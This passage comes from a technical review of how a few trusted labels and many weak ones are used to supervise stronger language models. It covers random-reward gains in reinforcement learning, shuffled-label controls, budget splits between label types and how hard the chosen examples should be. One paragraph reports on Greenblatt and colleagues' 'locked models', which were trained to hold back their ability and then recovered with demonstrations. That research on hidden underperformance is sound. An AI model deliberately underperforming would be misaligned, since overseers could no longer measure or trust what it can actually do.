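| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4, wrong but an answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| A large arbitrary number that the model never gives | 64.4 | 9.6 |

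These are each run's best scores on each test, so they somewhat overstate performance. With the arbitrary number as its label, the model never earned a reward, but it still gained 28.4 points on MATH500, compared with 38.8 with the original label. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a separate term in the training objective that encourages varied outputs regardless of reward. Training with that term alone raised the model's score to 63.4%.

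On the harder AIME, the arbitrary label produced only 2.9 of the 10.8 points. The exam has just 30 questions, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests a usable label matters more on harder problems.

### When random rewards work too

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from Qwen2.5-Math models even with rewards that were random, incorrect or based only on the answer's format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

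Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gains must come from something the model could already do. One explanation in *Checking the Checkers* is that clipping, which limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities, may amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly affect how varied the model's outputs are.

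Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have memorised the MATH500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with faulty rewards causes the model to recall memorised answers.

However, *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that models outside the Qwen family can benefit. It suggests that the model's initial strength may be what matters, but leaves the question open.

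More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the questions as well, training a version of OLMo-2 on random tokens with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction was the only mathematical content in the training, and the large gain depended on it.

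### A control with shuffled labels

An improvement after training on a few labels is therefore weak evidence that the content of the labels caused it. To check, the developer can train another copy of the student on the same cases with the labels shuffled. The prompts, answer format, number of labels of each kind and length of training stay the same, so the copies differ only in which label goes with which case.

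Suppose a student model gets 60% of unseen hard cases right before training on 200 trusted labels and 72% after. A copy trained with the same labels shuffled among the cases gets 68%. Eight of the 12 points then came from something other than correct answers to those cases, perhaps from learning the format or practising the task. The developer should repeat the comparison with several shuffles and random starting points, because results from such small sets can vary a lot.

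Shuffling can leave many labels right. If 80% of the labels are "correct" and 20% are "incorrect", an average of 68% will still match their cases after shuffling. Some of the shuffled copy's gain could therefore come from labels that are still right. Wrong labels can also do harm, as the answer "4" apparently did in the sail experiment, and this harm makes the trusted labels look more useful by comparison than they are.

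It is therefore worth training a third copy on the weak supervisor's labels for the same cases. In the first section's example, where the supervisor was right on 60% of hard cases, about 80 of 200 trusted labels would differ from the weak ones. Any reliable difference between this copy and the one trained on trusted labels comes from those corrections, which are what the developer pays the expert for.

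Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar check by fine-tuning their locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. This slightly raised performance on two of the four tasks, even though the answers were no better than before. The effect was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, so demonstration quality seems to explain most of the recovery.

### What a model cannot work out without labels

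If the student already has the skill, it might not need any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label the training examples itself and then fine-tuned it on the result. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (sum of log P(each label given its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

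The first part is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express one concept. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct. Without this penalty, the algorithm might give every example the same label, because identical labels are perfectly predictable. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping the changes that raise the score.

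Training on the model's own labels came close to training on correct labels. Llama models reached 77.0% with their own labels and 78.1% with correct ones when judging mathematics solutions, and 90.9% and 92.0% when judging whether answers were true. On a third task, telling which of two blog posts a man had written, the model reached 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones, while people reached only 60%. Trusted labels would have added almost nothing on this task, even though it is hard for human supervisors.

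Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right choice, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. It can presumably recognise the word "sun", but nothing it has learned about good poems singles out that word as the basis for choosing.

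A few labels might be enough to fix this, because they would only need to identify a rule that the model can already apply. If the model could choose among 1,000 equally plausible rules, and each label ruled out half of those remaining, ten labels would be enough. Real training is less efficient, but a small trusted set seems best suited to this kind of problem.

A few hundred human labels were not enough on some harder tests. Wen and colleagues also trained reward models for a chat assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. Training Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies that it had labelled itself gave results 6% better on average than training it on 512 pairs labelled by humans, and 5,000 human labels were better still. On two especially difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human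 labels were not chosen for difficulty, so 512 labels chosen from such difficult cases might have done better. Still, a few hundred labels may not always bring out what a strong model can do.

### Theories of what pretraining contributes

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain why weak supervision can bring out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) represents each input as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Each task has its own direction, called a feature, and the correct score depends only on how far the input lies along that direction. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for the exact direction to a much smaller space with *s* dimensions. The weak supervisor has already learned the direction of one task almost exactly.

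The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the smaller space, and the supervisor scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of scored inputs the student needs grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), regardless of *d*. With *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 scored inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that had to search the whole space would need at least on the order of 10,000.

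These are weak labels, and the result assumes that they are nearly right. The supervisor's average error must be at most about 1/√*s*, or 0.1 in this example. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will do better than that error allows. The proof also assumes simple two-layer networks, idealised random inputs and a particular mathematical form for the task. Awano and Suzuki confirmed their results on synthetic data.

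Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow for a more biased supervisor. In their model, pretraining places the student close enough to the correct rule for weak labels to pull it closer. If *r* is the student's distance from the correct rule, then

pull towards the correct rule ≥ μ*r*² − φ*r*

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would attract the student, and φ is an upper limit on the supervisor's bias. The pull is guaranteed to be positive only while *r* exceeds φ/μ. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, *r* will fall to about 0.2, after which the supervisor's bias may cancel any further progress. In this analysis, trusted labels would help by reducing φ, but more weak labels from the same supervisor would leave it unchanged.

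Yao and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a student without pretraining fails even when it learns from correct labels. They then tested hundreds of checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. Weak-to-strong training failed on the early checkpoints and worked on later ones, with a fairly distinct transition between the two.

The theory requires the main feature learned in pretraining to be aligned closely enough with the task. The preference for poems about the sun presumably fails this condition, because the model's representation of quality has nothing to do with the sun. Both papers also measure error as an average over all inputs, so a student could still copy its supervisor's mistakes on one rare kind of hard case.

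## Dividing a budget between weak and trusted labels

If a trusted label costs ten times as much as a weak one, buying 100 trusted labels means giving up 1,000 weak ones. Mallen and Belrose noticed that the OpenAI experiments never made this trade, and tested it. They found that a developer should buy only weak labels on a small budget, only trusted labels on a large one, and a mixture in between. Most of their trusted labels were on randomly chosen examples, so their results are only a rough guide to what a developer should spend on hard cases.

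### Weak labels first, trusted labels second

The tasks were seven sets of questions with two possible answers, similar to some of those in the OpenAI experiments. They covered everyday reasoning, school science, reading comprehension and grammar. The weak supervisor was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers finetuned it on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of each task and used its predictions as the weak labels.

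The strong student, Llama-3 8B, was 16 times larger. It trained first on weak labels and then on a separate set of examples with trusted labels. Its output layer started with random values, so before training it could only guess. In each stage, Mallen and Belrose set aside some of the labels to decide when to stop training and counted these towards the budget too.

They price a trusted label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. These prices are notional, since an expert's verdict on a hard case would cost far more than $1, but the division of the budget depends only on the ratios between the two prices and the budget.

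### What each budget should buy

Averaged over five tasks, the student did best with only weak labels at budgets up to $64, with a mixture at $256 and $512, and with only trusted labels from about $1,024 up. Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes.

They also report the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three of the tasks. The label counts below assume that the developer spends the whole budget:

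| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Trusted labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 1,200 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | about 4,100 | 87% |

The weak share is the fraction of labels that are weak, not the fraction of the budget spent on them. With a $257 budget, the best mixture has nine weak labels for every trusted one. Ten labels in that mixture cost $1.90, so the budget buys about 1,350 labels. About $122 goes to weak labels and $135 to trusted ones, which is close to an even split. The published shares are rounded to one decimal place, so the number of trusted labels could be anywhere from about 90 to 165.

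The $1,025 row includes 420 weak labels, which seems to contradict the claim that trusted labels alone are best from about $1,024. The disagreement is small, because those weak labels cost only $42, or 4% of the budget. It may come from averaging over three tasks instead of five.

Additional points of accuracy quickly became more expensive. Raising spending from $65 to $257 added seven points, while the last five points in the table cost more than $3,000.

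Prompting was a cheaper way to improve the student on a small budget. When Mallen and Belrose put two solved examples in every prompt, in both training and testing, accuracy at $65 rose from 70% to 75%. At the larger budgets, the gain was two points or less. Using trusted rather than weak labels for the examples in the prompt made little difference, although label quality mattered a lot in the finetuning data. A developer can therefore put weakly labelled examples in the prompt and save the trusted labels for training.

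### Spending the next dollar

The three regimes follow from a simple marginal rule, which is to spend the next dollar on whichever kind of label adds more accuracy per dollar:

accuracy per dollar = (accuracy added by the next batch of labels) / (cost of the batch)

At these prices, another 100 trusted labels are a better buy than another 1,000 weak ones only if they raise accuracy more.

On a small budget, weak labels work better than trusted ones because most of them are right and there are ten times as many. The student learns from them what the task is, and most of its answers move in the right direction. Once the student has learned nearly everything it can from weak labels, another thousand adds very little, and the money is better spent on trusted labels. If the developer can afford enough trusted labels to train the student almost fully on those alone, the weak stage no longer helps.

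A developer who applies the rule to very small batches could wrongly give up on trusted labels, because a handful of them may have no visible effect. Mallen and Belrose repeated their comparison with weak labels at $0.50 each. The best use of $17 was then to buy 17 trusted labels and no weak ones, but the student still scored 50%, no better than guessing. With $257, it scored at most 63% under any split, even with trusted labels only.

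Most of the 77% at $257 in the table probably came from the weak labels. The researchers also tried a version of the training that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, as Burns and colleagues had done. With weak labels at $0.01 each and a budget of $65, enough for up to 6,500 of them, this version reached 75% on weak labels alone. With weak labels at the original price of $0.10, the best mixture for $257 reached 76% in the same version, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Since 6,500 weak labels would have cost $650 at the original price, the mixture may well be a cheaper way to reach about 75%. But these results give little evidence that about 135 trusted labels take the student beyond what enough weak labels could do.

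Larger numbers of trusted labels were clearly worth buying. With the same confidence reward, the best way to spend $4,097 was entirely on trusted labels, even when each cost 100 times as much as a weak one, and accuracy reached 86%. With that many trusted labels, more weak labels were not worth buying at almost any price.

The quality of the weak labels also matters. When Mallen and Belrose replaced the weak supervisor with a Qwen model eight times larger, weak labels alone did better and the advantage of a mixture shrank.

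### Larger students need fewer trusted labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, to see how the tradeoff changes with the size of the student. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were right 70.2% of the time. They again cost a tenth as much as trusted labels.

Training on 256 or even 1,024 trusted labels brought out most of the knowledge of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 16 examples. The researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for that model, partly because OpenAI's finetuning service required at least ten examples and ten were already enough.

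This is encouraging for supervising very capable models with a few expert labels, but GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama models in more than size. OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, and it kept its existing output layer, whereas the Llama students had to learn a new one. GPT-4o-mini might have scored nearly as well without finetuning, in which case the 16 labels contributed little. The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner, but Mallen and Belrose still call their scaling results weak evidence. They suspect that larger models also benefit from mixtures, but at smaller budgets.

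### What changes when the trusted labels are on hard cases

In the first section's example, a trusted label on a hard case was five times as likely to correct a supervisor error as one on a random case. If only corrections mattered, choosing hard cases would be like cutting the price of trusted labels to a fifth, and the developer should start buying them at a much smaller budget.

That is probably too optimistic for small sets. The student that scored 50% after 17 trusted labels had not yet learned the task, and it might have learned even less from 17 labels on hard cases. Once a student has learned the task from many weak labels, corrections should matter more. Mallen and Belrose tried choosing the second-stage examples by the student's uncertainty, which helped at some budgets. But they did not identify the cases where the supervisor was unreliable, and they reported accuracy over whole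 test sets, so the five points between $1,025 and $4,097 could be improvements on hard cases, easy ones, or both.

The experiments also leave very high reliability untested, because none of the benchmarks was accurate enough to measure performance above 99%. A developer might want that level of performance before trusting a model to check code for security holes. The researchers think trusted labels might matter more at that level, because they settle the edge cases, or less, because a model that good already has a clear grasp of the task. They also tested only questions with two possible answers, and they expect other difficulties when a model has to write its own answers.

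### How many weak labels one trusted label is worth

Some later studies express the tradeoff as an exchange rate between noisy and clean labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier on 2,818 examples, with 20% of the labels wrong at random. These were about as useful as 1,098 clean examples, so one clean label was worth roughly 2.6 noisy ones. This ratio comes from a single run, and only its order of magnitude is reliable.

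*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) calculated a break-even price ratio, which is how many times more a clean label can cost than a noisy one before the same budget gives equal results with either. On one dataset of images of the Earth's surface, the ratio averaged 3.0 and ranged from 2.3 to more than 4 depending on the model.

At the prices used by Mallen and Belrose, where a trusted label costs ten times as much as a weak one, either figure would make it best to buy only weak labels. But they found the opposite on large budgets, probably because an exchange rate holds only for a particular amount of data and kind of error. More weak labels can make up for random errors but not systematic ones, and a small language model's errors are at least partly systematic. For hard cases, where the supervisor's errors tend to be systematic, a rate of two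 or three weak labels to one trusted label is probably too low.

A developer can also use trusted labels to vet the weak ones. *CAVA* (2026) tested this on images with unusually weak labels, each of which only ruled out one class, and a quarter of them were wrong. It used 2,000 clean labels to help decide which of 50,000 weak labels to keep, recycle or remove, and the resulting model reached 91.6% accuracy on a ten-class test. Training directly on the 2,000 clean labels gave 71.5% accuracy, and even 10,000 clean labels gave only 88.8%. The directly trained models started from scratch, though, and a pretrained student would probably learn much more from 2,000 labels. Vetting also cannot help where nearly all the weak labels for some kind of case are wrong, because few correct ones would be left to keep.

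### Why weak labels can make trusted ones go further

*Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyzes mathematically how a learner can combine a few trusted labels with many weak ones. The learner first trains on the weak labels to find useful features, which describe each example compactly. It then fits a simpler predictor on the trusted labels, using those features as an additional input. This second step needs fewer labels because it has much less to learn.

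Their main result concerns how fast the error falls as the number of trusted labels, *n*, grows. Error here means the excess over the error of the best predictor the method could find. With trusted labels alone, the usual guarantee is that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many trusted labels. With enough weak labels as well, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so the same cut takes only ten times as many trusted labels.

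The number of weak labels, *m*, has to grow much faster than *n* for this to work. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee has the form

error ≤ 1/*n* + 1/*n*^(αβ)

where the weak labels number at least *n*^β and the error in predicting them falls as 1/*m*^α. In a typical case α is 1/2. If the developer buys weak labels only in proportion to trusted ones, β is 1 and the second term is 1/√*n*, which is no better than the usual guarantee. To get 1/*n*, β must be 2, so doubling the trusted labels means quadrupling the weak ones. If the weak labels are continuous scores instead of categories, their number must grow as *n*⁴.

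Robinson and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs in ten categories. They simulated a fallible annotator with a network that was right 90% of the time. With trusted labels alone, doubling their number cut the student's error by about 27%. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of the number of trusted ones, each doubling of the trusted labels cut the error by about 49%. Part of the larger reduction must come from the weak labels, which quadrupled each time. They compared this only with using trusted labels alone, so it is hard to tell how much the trusted labels added beyond the weak ones.

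If the number of weak labels grows with the square of the number of trusted labels, weak labels should take up a growing share of the budget as it rises. Suppose a budget covers 100 trusted labels at $1 each and 10,000 weak labels at $0.10 each. The weak labels cost ten times as much as the trusted ones. Doubling the trusted set quadruples the weak set, so the weak labels then cost 20 times as much. Mallen and Belrose found instead that the weak labels' share fell to zero as the budget rose.

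Pretraining probably explains the difference. In the theory, the learner uses the weak labels to find good features. Llama-3 had already learned many useful features during pretraining, so a thousand or so weak labels may have been enough to identify the right ones. A developer with a strong pretrained student should therefore expect to need fewer weak labels than the theory implies.

A developer can still buy too few weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) examined a simplified student that learned only from weak labels. With 75 labels, the student fitted every one but did only about as well as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved at first, then got worse as training continued. A developer who buys many weak labels therefore also has to know when to stop training on them.

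The theory of Robinson and colleagues assumes that features that suit the weak labels also suit the correct ones, and this is least likely to hold on hard cases. Specifically, a change in the features that makes no difference to the predicted weak label should make little difference to the error in predicting the true one. In the earlier example, a reviewer passes every program with a certain kind of security hole, so a student trained on the reviewer's labels has no incentive to notice the hole. If the student learned its features only from those labels, it might have no feature for the hole and would have to learn one almost from scratch from the trusted labels. A pretrained student may already know about such holes, and a few trusted labels might then be enough to make it use that knowledge.

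### Re-estimating the split as labels arrive

A developer can't use any of these studies to work out the right split for a new task in advance. Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, suggest buying the labels in instalments and working out a new split before each one. They studied image segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to which object. A full annotation outlines everything in the image and can take more than 200 seconds, while a weak one only names what is in it. The researchers set the cost of a weak annotation at a twelfth of the cost of a full one.

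The method starts with a small batch of both weak and full labels. It trains many models on random subsets of the labels bought so far, such as half the weak ones with all the full ones, and scores each model on a test set. It then fits a Gaussian process to these scores, a statistical model that estimates the score for untried combinations and how uncertain each estimate is. Using these estimates, it looks for the cheapest purchase that should bring a set fraction of the improvement still available from the whole budget. With eight rounds, this fraction is an eighth in the first round, a seventh in the second and so on. The developer buys those labels and repeats the process.

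Gamazo Tejero and colleagues compared this with fixed splits on four datasets and found that no fixed split was best on all of them. Spending 90% of the budget on full annotations was best on eye scans but did badly on underwater photographs. The best split could also change with the budget. On one set of everyday photographs, spending 95% on full annotations gave excellent results with small budgets and below-average results with large ones. On that dataset, the weak share should have grown with the budget, as the theory of Robinson and colleagues implies. The researchers deliberately used models without pretraining, so the result is consistent with pretraining being the reason Mallen and Belrose found the reverse.

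Though not always the best, the adaptive method usually performed close to the best fixed split, which nobody could have known beforehand. It failed on the underwater photographs once the budget passed a certain size. The Gaussian process starts from the assumption that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of labels of each kind, and the score did not follow that pattern on that dataset.

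The same assumption could cause trouble with weak labels for a language model. Suppose that *w* weak labels add *a* × log *w* to the score and *t* trusted labels add *b* × log *t*. One more weak label then adds about *a*/*w*, and one more trusted label about *b*/*t*. The marginal rule says to divide each by its price and make the two equal:

*a* / (*w* × price of a weak label) = *b* / (*t* × price of a trusted label)

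The terms in brackets are the amounts spent on each kind of label. The formula therefore implies that the developer should divide the money in the ratio *a* to *b* whatever the budget. But in the results of Mallen and Belrose, the weak labels' share of the money fell from 100% to about 47%, then 4%, then nothing as the budget grew, so their benefit must have levelled off faster than a logarithm does. A developer who adapts the method to weak-to-strong training should use a curve that can flatten out completely for weak labels, or they will keep buying weak labels for too long.

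In the first round with a language model, the developer might spend $257 on about 1,200 weak and 135 trusted labels and train a student on all of them. A second student, trained without half the weak labels, worth $61, scores 0.5 points lower than the first. A third, trained without half the trusted labels, worth $68, scores two points lower than the first, so the next instalment should go mostly to trusted labels. If the developer cares about hard cases, the students should be scored only on those, since the split that is best for average accuracy may be wrong for hard cases.

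The additional training runs should cost little compared with the labels. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimate that training a model of up to 8 billion parameters on one example costs at most a thousandth as much as a human annotation. They studied a different division, between example answers for finetuning and feedback for reinforcement learning, and found that a wide range of splits did nearly as well as the best one. The range that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one, so the developer could try splits on a small student first.

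A similarly wide range of splits may work for weak and trusted labels. With a budget of $1,025, Mallen and Belrose obtained 82% both with 30% weak labels in plain training and with 90% weak labels when they added the confidence reward. If both runs spent the full budget, the first used about 420 weak labels and 980 trusted ones, and the second about 4,900 weak and 540 trusted. But the range looks wider the more loss one accepts. Wang and colleagues' most generous tolerance was 10% of the best score, and under it the 77% student would count as nearly as good as the 82% one.

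Other schemes decide more than the overall split. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses a small labelled set at the start to set the probability that each example gets a correct label or a human preference between AI outputs. *Instance-wise Supervision-level Optimization in Active Learning* (2025) chooses for each image between a rough label, such as "sparrow", and an exact one, such as "song sparrow". *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) aims to keep errors in a finished dataset below a set limit by sending examples to an expert where necessary, and it adds a second weak source. Using GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 8%, but choosing between the two for each article saved about 42%. A second weak supervisor with different weaknesses may therefore be a better use of the budget than more labels from the first.

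Measuring the results of any scheme also takes trusted labels. Mallen and Belrose had large test sets with known answers, which they did not charge to the budget. A developer who starts with $257 and needs 200 trusted labels for testing has only $57 left for training. Even with 200 test labels, the margin of error of about 5.5 points mentioned earlier is far too wide to detect the half-point and two-point differences in the example above. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this error, because every run is tested on the same 200 cases. On a small budget, it may be more sensible to pick a split that worked on a similar task and keep the test labels for deciding whether the finished student is good enough.

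## How difficult the labelled cases should be

A developer who has decided to buy 200 trusted labels still has to choose which cases to label. The evidence is mixed on whether training on the hardest cases helps. Hard problems worked best in a study of reinforcement learning, but the hardest examples made models worse in a study of preference training. Older work on images found that easy examples are better when there are very few labels, and hard ones are better when there are many.

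Most of these studies measured how hard an example is for the model being trained, but the developer is worried about cases that are hard for the weak supervisor. The studies also had no large set of weak labels to cover the easy cases. Both differences affect what a developer should conclude from the results.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

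advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they all score the same, so every advantage is 0 and the label has no effect on the model.

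If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts includes both successes and failures is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when *p* is 0.5, 34% when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% when *p* is 0.01. Problems of medium difficulty therefore look best at the start. But *p* rises during training, so the model soon solves the medium problems every time, and some of the hard ones only then start to become useful.

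Pikus and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. Each model first attempted every problem in the training pool five or ten times. The researchers then trained copies of it on the easiest tenth of the pool, the hardest tenth, a tenth from the middle, or a random tenth. That was about 750 mathematics problems or just 12 puzzles. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points:

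| Task and model | Easy | Medium | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Puzzles, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Labelling hard problems worked best in every comparison. On GSM8K, hard problems beat random ones by only 1 to 5 points, while easy problems were far behind. A random tenth of the mathematics pool already contains about 75 of the hardest problems, which may be why it did so well. On the puzzles, hard problems beat random ones by 4 to 15 points, but the test had only about 125 puzzles, so a 4-point difference is about five puzzles. The clearest lesson is to avoid a set made up entirely of easy problems.

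The researchers also counted how often a group had mixed results. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, groups had mixed results in 4% of training steps with easy problems and 34% with hard ones. Across all models and tasks, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. It does not fully explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B had more mixed groups with medium problems than with randomly chosen ones (25% against 19%) but improved less.

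Difficulty mattered much less for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started from a lower score. It gained 36.5 points from easy problems, 39.4 from random ones and 40.3 from hard ones. Even the easiest problems produced mixed groups 21% of the time, so the model could learn from every difficulty level. Part of such large gains on grade-school mathematics may also come from learning the answer format, as in the sail experiment described earlier.

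This is hard to apply to a labelling budget because Pikus and colleagues ranked problems by how often the model got them right, which requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. A developer who followed the same procedure would buy 7,473 trusted labels and train on about 750 of them. The paper also proposes a simpler rule, training on the problems the model usually gets wrong, but that rule needs all the answers too.

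In a test of the simpler rule, Qwen3-4B reached 84% on GSM8K after training on 409 problems it had usually got wrong, but only 77% after training on a set of 1,000 that also included problems it could already solve. The runs lasted 1,000 steps with one problem per step, so the model went through the smaller set more than twice. This is good evidence that hard problems are a better use of limited training time. But a developer with 200 trusted labels can train on them many times, so training time is less of a constraint.

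Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems generalizes better to harder tests. They gave the Qwen3-4B models 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, with eight tries at each. The model trained on hard problems solved six of the 15 (40%) at least once, and the untrained model solved five (33%). A difference of one problem is too small to support the claim.

### The hardest examples in preference training

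Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model directly on pairs of replies, one of which the label marks as better. For each pair, it computes how far training has shifted the model towards the better reply, compared with a copy from before training:

margin = β × (change in log-probability of the better reply − change in log-probability of the worse one)

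loss = −log σ(margin)

Here β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is high when the model favours the reply labelled as worse.

To find the difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model on one half and recorded its loss on each pair in the other. They did this in both directions for three different splits and averaged each pair's losses. Then they trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using either all the pairs or only the easier ones.

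All four models did better on both datasets when trained without the difficult pairs. On the larger dataset, including the hardest half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The win rate is how often a judge model picks the trained model's replies over GPT-4 Turbo's. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs did harm because many of them had wrong labels. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset didn't help, but that can only rule out that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping all the labels would make 70% wrong. A better test used a separate reward model to select which labels to flip. This raised one model's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, while training on only the easier half raised it to 28.9%. The reward model may have been inaccurate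 on the difficult pairs, so label errors could still explain some of the harm.

Gao and colleagues think the difficult pairs are beyond what the models can learn, and larger models did tolerate more of them. In a comparison of Qwen models, the best share of the data to keep rose from the easiest 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to the easiest 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. So even the smallest model benefited from moderately difficult pairs.

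The two training methods also treat impossible examples differently, which may help explain why the studies disagree. In GRPO, a problem that the model never solves has no effect. In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is about 0.05 for a pair the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 3 and 0.95 for one it ranks wrongly by the same amount. The pairs that the model gets most badly wrong therefore get the most weight, whether or not it can learn anything general from them.

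This filter can discard trusted labels if a developer applies it to a mixture of weak and trusted labels. Suppose an expert corrects a few labels from the reviewer who passes every program with a certain kind of security hole. A model trained on the rest of the data would predict the reviewer's answer, so the expert's corrections would have a very high loss and the filter would discard them. It makes more sense to filter only the weak labels, where a high loss is more likely to mean a mistake.

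The result is also weak evidence about small sets or hard tests, because Gao and colleagues kept at least half of the pairs in datasets of thousands and measured the quality of replies to ordinary requests. They warn that their method tends to favour longer replies and that they validated it only for DPO.

### Difficulty and variety in a set of 1,000

Supervised finetuning on worked solutions is different again, because the student can learn from a solution it would never have found itself. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. They started with 59,000 questions and removed those that were badly formatted or that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then drew from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions because harder questions usually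 take more reasoning. They also included 384 questions from sources they considered good enough not to need further filtering.

They compared this set with others from the same pool. The scores are percentages, and GPQA Diamond is a test of PhD-level science questions:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random questions | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
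| 1,000 chosen by quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 questions | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Choosing the 1,000 questions with the longest solutions, without regard to variety, gave the best GPQA score, 59.6%, but lower scores than the combined criteria on the mathematics tests. On AIME, the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall ran from 0 to 36.7 points, which is wide because the exam has few problems. For example, the model trained on questions chosen by the combined criteria solved 15 problems, and the one trained on randomly chosen questions solved 11.

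Difficulty therefore seems to help when combined with variety. *LIMO* also found harder problems more useful than easy ones, and a theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), supports choosing training tasks that are diverse, relevant and hard. If 200 hard cases all contained the same kind of security hole, they would probably teach the student less than 200 that covered many kinds.

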